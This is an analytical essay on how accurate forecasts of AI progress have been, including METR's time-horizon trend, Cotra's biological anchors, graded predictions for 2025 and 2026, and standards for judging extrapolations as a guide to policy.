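If the trend continues, more data will reduce an error in the slope. A wrong choice of curve is harder to detect. Moss's three rising curves reach a 125-year horizon more than two years apart, but they stay so close over the next few doublings that an extra year of data may not distinguish them.

A forecaster can also fit the right curve to the past and still be wrong because the trend changes. The cost of building coal power plants in the United States fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. Farmer and Lafond didn't model such breaks, but their data contain several, and they conclude that breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. That conclusion is about the average over many technologies, so it doesn't help much with a single trend, where one break can account for the whole error.

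METR's trend may soon break in this way. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour programming task among several workers, because each step depends on the last. They can easily divide a month-long project, and projects that take years almost always consist of smaller pieces. An AI system that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to complete much larger projects, with some copies managing and others carrying out the pieces. Its horizon, measured in the hours one person would need, could then suddenly grow much faster. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

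Errors also accumulate from one step of a forecast to the next. If a prediction requires five things to be true and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance that all five are true is only 33 percent. If each has a 90 percent chance, it rises to 59 percent. This calculation assumes that the five are independent, which they usually aren't. If all five depended entirely on investors' enthusiasm, for example, the chance would stay at 80 percent. Developers can also make up for one failure with something else, such as longer training runs when chips are scarce. Multiplying the probabilities therefore helps show the risk in a forecast with many steps, but it can overstate that risk.

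For forecasts of quantities, dependence between the steps increases the total error. Suppose four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of three, are multiplied together. If their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. If the errors all go the same way, the product is off by a factor of 81. But some steps shrink errors. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, ten times more training compute almost tripled the time horizon, so a forecaster who overestimated compute tenfold would overestimate the horizon by only one and a half doublings.

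### Biological anchors, the extreme case

Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020 shows how wide the range can become. It first estimates how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and then asks when they could afford it. Since nobody had observed the first quantity, Cotra estimated it from six comparisons with biology:

- One comparison uses the computation a human brain performs during childhood, and another uses all the computation in the evolution of humans from the first animals with neurons.
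- Three start from the brain's computing power, infer how many parameters an equally capable model would have, and then estimate how much data it would need. They differ in how much computation it takes to learn from one piece of data. Predicting a word takes little, but learning from the outcome of a long project takes far more.
- The last one sets the number of parameters by the size of the human genome.

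Cotra weighted each comparison and combined them. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, the result gives meaningful probability to everything from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, a range of 26 orders of magnitude, or about 86 doublings. Crossing that range would take 43 years if physical compute grew fourfold a year, or 24 years if effective compute grew twelvefold a year.

The commenter objects that Cotra then used single values for the price of compute, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend, so her final probabilities leave out any uncertainty about those three. The commenter also considers her forecast of falling prices too optimistic, and concludes that the model should barely change the mind of someone who expected human-level AI in 10 to 100 years. Someone pointed out in reply that adding uncertainty spreads the probability in both directions, so it raises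 the chance that AI arrives early as well as late.

A forecasting tournament later supplied a second opinion on these inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, about risks to humanity. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's numbers:

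| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2024 | Above both by 2023 |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | By 2023, above the superforecasters' figure but under a tenth of Cotra's |
| Time for spending on that run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 8 to 12 months up to 2025 |
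| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 9 months in the past |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | Too early to tell |

The spending figures in the last column come from Epoch AI, which finds that investment has grown two- to threefold a year. Spending can't keep growing that fast until 2050, so the long-run forecasts may still prove accurate. The questions also differed somewhat. For example, the superforecasters estimated the retail price of chips, while Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get.

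The doubling time of spending made the most difference. Over 25 years, spending grows about a thousandfold if it doubles every 2.5 years, but eightfold if it doubles every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Their most aggressive inputs gave a date of about 2065, and their most conservative ones gave a date after 2100. Meanwhile, Cotra had moved her own median from 2050 to 2040.

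The superforecasters probably wouldn't accept any of these dates. With their inputs, the model gives a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly they said 3.75 percent. They also gave a 3 percent chance of the economic growth that defines it by 2100, which is inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same kind of mistake, giving 16 percent by 2070 and 10 percent by 2100. People who are very good at forecasting the next year or two may have no reliable method for forecasting the next fifty.

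### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts about the near future can be checked sooner. Around the end of 2024, the publication AI Digest asked people to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median answers of 421 participants look good on most benchmarks:

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
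|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion a year | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

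The table gives two starting values for some benchmarks because OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering. The errors look larger when compared with the progress people expected. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast implied a gain of 16 points from o3's 71.7 percent, but models gained 9. On Cybench, people expected a gain of 27 points, and models gained 47.

The revenue forecast was the furthest off. Participants extrapolated two- to threefold growth, but revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. The starting figure was also a few months old, and a better one would have been about $6.4 billion. Tripling that still gives only $19 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth. Participants overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

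Cotra came third in this survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. In January 2026, her median forecast for METR's 50 percent time horizon at the end of that year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She started from the long-run trend and raised her estimate in case the recent speedup was real.

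The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. Her new guess was over 100 hours, two doublings above her old median and well beyond her 80th percentile. She based this partly on the fact that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. It may never be clear whether either guess was right, because both lie beyond the range that METR could measure reliably.

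Another of her January predictions has been much closer. She assumed the Epoch Capabilities Index would keep growing by 15.5 points a year and predicted that it would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026. In September, Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra listed the model's score as 167.

METR's 2025 trend was also too slow. If the horizon had doubled every 207 days from o3's 110 minutes, it would have reached about five hours by the time Claude Opus 4.6 came out, less than half of METR's estimate for that model. Part of the gap arose because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

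*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified reaching 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June, though its revenue of about $20 billion a year slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions, such as unreliable but useful coding agents, were on schedule.

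The 65 percent figure depends on how the Project averaged its results. Averaging over categories such as compute and revenue gave a pace between 58 and 66 percent, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The Project prefers the lower figures because almost half of the individual predictions concerned compute. The scenario has AI taking over all coding at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. Adjusting for a pace of 58 percent would move that date to spring 2028, and adjusting for 84 percent would move it to spring 2027.

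The grade for time horizons is even less clear. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the Project's model that matched the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the Project originally published, which contained an error. Progress on how much AI speeds up research also got a low grade. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, someone from the Project's side said this was mostly because the Project had lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025, not because growth since then had been so slow, and added that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction.

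It is also unclear whose forecast the scenario was. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. During 2025, both men came to expect later dates. At the time of the grading, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right, though the post's author also worked on *AI 2027*. The errors it lists include two events that came earlier than Kokotajlo expected. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

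In 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated benchmark trends and expected models to solve FrontierMath as early as 2027. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part, in September 2026, after Epoch AI had corrected many faulty problems. On this benchmark, models improved faster than the extrapolation predicted. Epoch AI also expected models to solve RE-Bench in 2027, and that forecast remains open.

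It expected them to solve SWE-bench Verified in 2026, but the benchmark stopped being a useful test first. An OpenAI audit that February examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84 percent. Faulty tests, more than misjudgment of the models, may therefore explain why the prediction of 88 percent for 2025 was wrong. But Epoch AI found that 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so models can pass some of the faulty tests.

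| Forecast | Made | Method | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* | 2021 | Detailed scenario | Mostly right, according to a later co-author |
| Superforecasters' cost of the largest training run | 2022 | Often a small multiple of current cost | Too low within a year |
| AI Digest survey, benchmarks | End of 2024 | Trends and judgement | Two close, two too low, one too high |
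| AI Digest survey, revenue | End of 2024 | Often growth of 2- to 3-fold | Too low by almost half |
| METR's 207-day trend | 2025 | Exponential | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*, events of 2025 | April 2025 | Scenario and model | About 65% of predicted pace, graded by its authors |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | 2025 | Benchmark trend | Too slow, judging by Tier 4 |
| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | 2025 | Benchmark trend | No fair test, because the benchmark was flawed |
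| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve | February 2026 | S-curve | Horizons passed its ceiling |
| Cotra, 24-hour time horizon | January 2026 | Long-run trend, raised somewhat | Cotra considered it too low a month later |
| Cotra, Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2026 | Linear trend | Close to target by September |

Forecasts that simply extended older trends were more often too low, while the most detailed forecast of rapid progress was too high on most of its numbers. These forecasts aren't a random sample, because most of the forecasters write about AI for a living or follow it closely, and only forecasts that someone revisited could be included.

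### What one to three years can show about ten doublings

A good one-year record is some evidence that a forecaster has judged the current slope well, but much weaker evidence that they can predict where the trend will bend. With seven years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula makes the typical error of a five-year forecast 2.7 times that of a one-year forecast, measured in logarithms. Someone whose one-year forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5 should therefore expect, even without a change of regime, to be off by a factor of three after five years, the time that ten doublings of training compute would take.

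The AI Digest survey shows that one year's results can do little to settle disagreements about longer timelines. Participants who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. One reason the groups did similarly is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Lifland and Erdil, for example, differ largely over how closely benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI, so an accurate forecast of the scores doesn't favour either view.

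Three years of one-year-ahead forecasts provide only three separate years of evidence, however many people and questions are involved, because the forecasters were all predicting the same events. If OpenAI hadn't released o3, the accuracy of almost everyone's forecasts would have changed together.

Even a short record can show that forecasters are too confident. By 2023, the amount of compute per dollar was outside the superforecasters' 90 percent range for 2024, and Cotra's estimate for the end of 2026 moved outside her middle range within a month. Forecasters who make such errors over a year have good reason to widen their five-year ranges, though they can't tell from the record in which direction they will be wrong.

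Forecasts of compute alone have had something closer to a long test. Epoch AI found that the trend as of 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024, a span of eight or nine doublings, but it made the comparison when it already knew that the trend had held. Training compute has doubled about 28 times since 2010, which gives fewer than three separate stretches of ten doublings, and the roughly twelve doublings in METR's original data give only one.

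## What critics require before they call a forecast well founded

Critics who call long-range AI forecasts speculative can mean at least four things. A forecast may reach far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it. It may extend a trend whose cause nobody understands. Its result may depend mostly on numbers the forecaster chose. People may also have to act on it before anyone can check it. More data or a better model can fix some of these problems but not all.

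### Four meanings of "speculative"

The common objection that a forecast extends far beyond its data is weak by itself. Scientists use observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a large one will occur, although nobody has ever seen a large one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor consider this extrapolation sound because asteroids are a purely physical system. Progress in AI also depends on research and governance, which nobody knows how to model in the same way.

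Critics mainly object that the forecasts don't identify a mechanism that would keep the trend going. *AI scaling myths* (2024) grants that larger models have gained new abilities so far, but says that no law governs this and that nothing in the record shows it will continue indefinitely. It leans towards the view that models learn only the kinds of tasks their training data contain. If so, progress should stop when the data contain no new kinds of task.

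The essay appeared in June 2024, a few months before reasoning models. Since then, the longest time horizon METR has measured has grown from minutes to at least 16 hours. That counts against a sceptical forecast for those two years, but it doesn't refute the essay, because much of the growth came from new training methods and not from scale alone. Narayanan and Kapoor subtitled the essay "Scaling will run out. The question is when." They give no date there, so no result in any particular year could prove them wrong.

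Other critics object to the numbers a forecaster puts in. Titotal raised this objection, among others, to the *AI 2027* model. Erdil's estimate of a 20 percent chance of finding a human-level algorithm by 2030 shows how much the inputs matter. It assumes that developers have already used 10³⁰ FLOP and that evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵. If developers have used only 10²⁶, the low end of Erdil's range, the chance falls to 16 percent. If 10⁴⁰ would have been enough for evolution, it rises to 30 percent. Forecasters can answer this objection by showing how much the result changes with the inputs, although that doesn't establish which inputs are right.

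Finally, critics complain that nobody can check the forecast. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish two claims about scaling. The weak claim is that a model's error falls along a power law as compute grows, which an experiment could refute. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that no experiment can refute it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. A forecast that METR's time horizon will reach one month by a given date can be checked, but a forecast of "human-level AI" often can't. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions of when AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

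### When extrapolation is justified, according to Armstrong

The most detailed standards come from outside AI. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data* from the handbook *Principles of Forecasting*, reviews studies that compared forecasts with outcomes, mostly for sales, prices and populations. He recommends extrapolation when people need a very large number of forecasts or know little about the subject, when conditions are stable, when experts would be biased, or when someone needs a benchmark for judging a policy change.

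AI fits the last two conditions well. Many AI forecasters work in the field or have publicly committed to a date, and extrapolating a trend leaves less room for their hopes and fears to influence the forecast. Stability is more doubtful, since the trend changed speed around 2024. Armstrong warns that pure extrapolation is dangerous when much is changing.

Armstrong's example is the price of gasoline in the United States. By 1981 it had risen steeply for three years, and simple extrapolation predicted ever higher prices. But Armstrong attributes the rise to collusion among oil producers, which economists expect to break down. He therefore drew a line from the 1981 price back to the long-term trend by 1987, and this forecast worked well up to 1997. He made it years after the event, so its success is weaker evidence than that of a forecast published in 1981, though he says he followed a guideline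 Julian Simon had used for forecasts at the time.

METR's faster trend since 2024 raises a similar question, because reasoning models may have caused either a temporary burst or a lasting change of pace. Armstrong thinks forecasters can answer such questions better from knowledge of the causes than from the data. Armstrong and Collopy (1993) tested a simple version of this idea in *Causal Forces*. They classified trends by whether the known causes pushed them up, pushed them down or acted in one of three other ways, and weighted the extrapolations accordingly, which made the forecasts more accurate.

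Armstrong is much more critical of forecasts in which growth speeds up. Adding an acceleration term improved accuracy in one of eight studies and reduced it in five. This is a reason for caution about the AI Futures Project's shrinking doubling times. But the studies didn't cover situations where anyone would expect acceleration, and the Project has arguments for expecting it.

For long forecasts of exponential growth, Armstrong suggests damping, which means assuming that growth gradually slows. Suppose the first year brings *g* doublings and each later year brings a fraction φ of the growth of the year before. After *t* years, the total is

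doublings = *g* × (1 − φ^*t*) / (1 − φ)

METR's long-run trend gives 1.86 doublings a year. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, damping changes the forecasts as follows:

| Growth compared with the year before | Time to a one-month horizon | Time to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 10 percent lower | 2.9 years | 17 years |
| 20 percent lower | 3.4 years | Never |

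Even a slowdown too small to notice in a year or two can determine whether a longer forecast comes true. In a test on 1,001 series, damping the trend, which means assuming it gradually flattens, made forecasts substantially more accurate, especially at long range. But only a fifth of the yearly series needed damping, so Armstrong's evidence doesn't show that trends usually slow down.

He also distrusts uncertainty ranges based on how well a curve fits past data. In a study of telephone sales, 95 percent ranges calculated this way contained only 81 percent of the actual values, while ranges calculated from the errors of earlier forecasts contained 95 percent.

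Conservative assumptions can also cause errors. In a large forecasting competition, one widely used method assumed that trends would add a constant amount each period, which is more conservative than assuming exponential growth. When it forecast six years ahead, 33 percent of the actual values were above its 95 percent range and 9 percent were below. Armstrong's evidence comes mostly from business and economic data over a few years, so it is more useful for understanding forecasters' errors than for predicting how fast AI will grow.

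### What a forecast needs before it can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter test for forecasts that governments act on. They don't object to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions. But they argue that a government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, particularly if a policy imposes a heavy burden and some people bear much more of it than others. One of their examples is a restriction on releasing AI models openly.

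Critics accept three kinds of justification. An inductive forecast uses the frequency of similar past events (the reference class), as a car insurer does with accidents. A deductive forecast uses a theory that people have good reason to trust. A forecast with neither basis is a personal judgement, which others can rely on only if the forecaster has a good record on comparable questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this test to estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They conclude that none of the three justifications works, because nothing comparable has happened before, nobody has a tested theory, and forecasters disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 0.12 percent or less.

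A forecaster's good record isn't enough either, because the usual scoring rules hardly penalize overestimating the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it exactly, and the second does the same except that he reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would score better.

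Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to find suitable comparisons for AI risk in *AI Reference Classes* and called the result a non-speculative case for concern. The starting estimate for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the comparisons. The highest figure is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so the comparisons make the risk hard to dismiss but don't give policymakers a usable number.

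Forecasts of AI capability are easier to test than forecasts of rare events. METR's trend spans several years, past forecasts of other technologies provide a reference class for how quickly errors grow, and a one-year forecast can be checked after a year. The argument about rare events doesn't apply to a measurement that changes every few months, but it does apply when a forecaster moves from a measured trend to something that has never happened, such as AI taking over all of AI research.

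In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, a view that also relies on a reference class. Sarma and colleagues cite that essay for its parallel with the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. The parallel is informative, but software spreads without new wiring or factories, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Anyone who uses electrification to forecast slow change has to explain why AI belongs in the same class, just as anyone who extrapolates a trend has to explain why it will continue.

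### What the 2026 review finds missing

Most of the gaps that Sarma and colleagues identify apply to the whole field. Nobody can score forecasts of general intelligence, because it hasn't arrived. Tests become too easy within a couple of years, and outsiders can't continuously track what the newest AI models can do. Influential forecasting models come from single teams, and others haven't systematically tried to reproduce their results. Weather and economic forecasting, by contrast, have many competing groups and decades of corrections.

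The lack of outside checks is less serious for some forecasts in this debate, because outsiders have reanalysed METR's data and found errors in Hoffmann's formula and the *AI 2027* model. But these checks were voluntary, and they came after the forecasts had become influential.

Another problem is that a benchmark may not be independent of the company whose models it tests. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. Epoch AI had used the test for its own forecasts. OpenAI's involvement makes scores on the test harder to trust as a measure of progress, though it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

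People's impressions of how much AI helps them can also be wrong. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025 took 19 percent longer to do their work but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Newer tools may well help more, but the result is a good reason not to use staff surveys as the main measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

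Sarma and colleagues also rate the signals that decision-makers use, according to how consistent and independent they are:

| Signal | Rating |
|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High |
| Investment in AI | High |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High |
| Continued scaling laws | Medium |
| Specific dates | Low |
| Economic forecasts | Low |

The third rating seems too generous. The review warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can make them wrong in the same direction. If experts, prediction markets and modellers all reacted to the same new models, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than three. The review makes a similar point about investment, since the companies that spend the most are often the ones that predict the earliest dates.

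### Six standards

These sources don't offer a common checklist, but together they support six requirements:

- The forecaster states what drives the trend and what has to continue for the forecast to come true.
- The measure captures the ability that people care about, over the whole range of the forecast.
- The forecaster compares several plausible curves and judges them by the same kind of error.
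- Someone has tested the method on earlier data over the same distance, which for AI means the same number of doublings.
- The stated uncertainty covers the possibility that the curve itself is wrong.
- The forecast implies dated results that could refute it well before the final date.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can meet the fifth requirement, because no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong. But the errors of past forecasts can provide a rough estimate. Farmer and Lafond measured how far simple extrapolations had missed for 53 technologies, including every case in which the trend had changed or the curve was wrong. This helps only if AI behaves like those technologies, but the resulting range has some evidence behind it.

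METR's forecast of a one-month horizon can be tested over the same distance. Going from o3's horizon of 110 minutes to a month of 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, as did going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5's 320. A forecaster in March 2023 could have drawn a line from GPT-2's two seconds to GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, which gives a doubling time of about 222 days. That line reaches 320 minutes in early 2027, about 15 months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The test is crude, with only two starting points, and GPT-4's horizon was longer on METR's original tasks, which would make the forecast less late. Still, an error of about a year over 6.5 doublings would leave the one-month forecast useful.

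### The forecasters' replies

People who extrapolate say a continuing trend is the normal assumption, so anyone who expects a change has to explain why. Scott Alexander argues this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, and Armstrong agrees that people who know little about a subject should often assume the future will resemble the past. But "no change" can mean a constant level or a constant growth rate. In another chapter of the same handbook, *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2001), Armstrong describes a study of 98 series of product sales, in which assuming that sales would not change was as accurate as any of five other methods.

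Predicting that AI capabilities would stay at their current level would have been wrong every year for more than a decade, so a constant growth rate is a better starting assumption. But forecasters still have to choose between METR's doubling times of 89 and 196 days. Assuming a constant growth rate therefore supports a forecast of continued growth over the next few years, but not a particular date far beyond the existing data.

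Others reply that people who refuse to extrapolate are also making a forecast. Erdil's example is a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows. AI could affect 20 percent of tasks, and automation would be profitable for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Costs on these tasks fall by 15 percent, so productivity rises by 17.6 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 17.6 percent gives about 0.8 percent.

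This calculation assumes that for ten years AI will be useful for much the same tasks as today, although it doesn't extrapolate a capability trend. If AI could profitably do half of all tasks with the same savings, the gain would be 8.8 percent. Erdil considers the original figure reasonable for better versions of existing language models, but not for whatever AI becomes in a decade. He also mentions a 2012 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked experts how far AI had progressed towards human ability in the previous 20 years and extrapolated that the rest would take a century or more. Low forecasts can therefore also depend on a doubtful extrapolation.

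This reply is effective against anyone who treats doubt about a fast forecast as evidence for a slow one. In a comment on the blog AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander made the same objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. He asked how they could be confident that restrictive policies are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if forecasts of AI risk are unreliable. But someone who doubts a forecast can decline to choose a date and look for policies that work for several possible dates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates, and Englander accepts that part of their argument.

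Another reply is that governments and companies can't wait for proof. Sarma and colleagues argue carefully that if very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe, whereas preparing too early may only mean paying sooner for experts and testing facilities that are useful anyway. But they also acknowledge that badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors or stop useful research, that nobody can count the inventions lost as a result, and that a small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any expense.

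They solve this by separating actions that are useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test models, from those that make sense only on a short one, such as strict near-term limits on development. This answers the complaint that preparation must wait, but it doesn't strengthen the forecast itself. It also suggests that more burdensome actions should require stronger evidence. A forecast that fails several of the six standards may justify hiring evaluators but not prohibiting a technology.

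Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular pace. Chip companies came to plan around it, and Gordon Moore himself said it had become more or less self-fulfilling. Investors may similarly pay for new data centres because they believe a projection of AI compute. Their belief would make the projection more likely to come true, but if they lost confidence, growth could slow faster than physical limits suggest.

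Epoch AI has a more specific defence, that its predictions of AI's abilities in 2030 are only a minimum because they leave out entirely new ones. This is a good answer to people who think the forecast omits too much. But calling the forecast a minimum implies that the outcome will probably not be lower, which requires stronger evidence against a slowdown than a central estimate would. The defence also doesn't cover the compute projection, which extends the current trend and could easily be too high if money or chips run short.

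### How the International AI Safety Report handles the years to 2030

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats several paths for AI progress to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for example because data or energy runs short. It could continue at recent rates, or it could accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up AI research.

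This takes the choice of model seriously, unlike most single forecasts, and fits the finding that METR's data can't distinguish between several curves. But a range that includes both a plateau and a sharp acceleration excludes almost nothing, so no result before 2030 is likely to refute it. It can help a government check whether its plans would work on each path, but not decide when to act. Frequent revision partly makes up for this. According to Sarma and colleagues, the first edition appeared in January 2025 and needed two updates that autumn because capabilities were advancing too fast for a yearly report.

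### Five forecasts against the standards

The six standards give quite different results for the main forecasts in this debate:

| Standard | Epoch AI: 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | METR: one-month horizon | AI Futures Project: automated coder | Direct Approach: human-level AI | Ge and colleagues: single S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mechanism | Yes: money, chips, power | No: extends measured results | Yes, in detail | Yes: imitation of human text | Weak: assumes a ceiling |
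| Valid measure | Yes, but companies disclose little | For checkable software tasks | Uncertain link from horizons to a whole job | No: loss on internet text | Same as METR |
| Rival curves compared | Partly: slower paths in separate work | Partly, and more fully by Moss | Partly: constant and shrinking doubling times | No: one scaling law | Yes, but on unequal terms |
| Backtest at the same distance | Nearly: 8 to 9 of 10 doublings, in hindsight | Only the crude one above: about a year late | No: about 15 doublings needed, about 13 on record | No: at least 23 doublings | No: scored on the fitted data |
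| Uncertainty about the model | Reasons for a change named, without odds | Covers the slope but not the shape | Wide inputs, one structure | Wide inputs, one structure | No |
| Early milestones | Yes: run sizes, chips, power | Yes, if tests can measure them | Yes: dated steps in *AI 2027* | Hardly any | Yes, and it failed them |

Epoch AI's compute projection comes closest to meeting all of the critics' requirements, mainly because chips and power stations are easier to count than abilities. Its weakest point is that it gives no probability. Epoch AI names events that would break the trend, but doesn't say whether the chance of missing 10²⁹ FLOP is one in ten or one in two.

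METR offers no explanation for its trend, but its forecast extrapolates only a short distance and can be tested against every new model. The Direct Approach has an elegant explanation, but it depends on a loss so close to the theoretical minimum that present experiments can't locate it, and a forecaster would learn very little about whether it is right from the next few years of models. For a forecast over five doublings, the chance to be proved wrong soon matters more than an explanation. Over fifteen, the lack of an explanation becomes much more serious, because the trend has more time to change for reasons the forecaster hasn't considered.

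The AI Futures Project states more of its assumptions than almost anyone else, explains the reasoning behind its model in detail, and has published a grade for its own early predictions. That makes its forecast unusually open to criticism. But evidence about how doubling times change at horizons of months or years is still missing, so the project's date for an automated coder depends on chosen numbers and is speculative in that sense.

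Ge and colleagues' single S-curve was wrong, but it met the last standard better than the Direct Approach did, because one new model was enough to refute it. That model would not have refuted a forecast of a plateau at some unspecified later date, or a forecast that AI will eventually reach human level, so neither would have given anyone a reason to change their mind.
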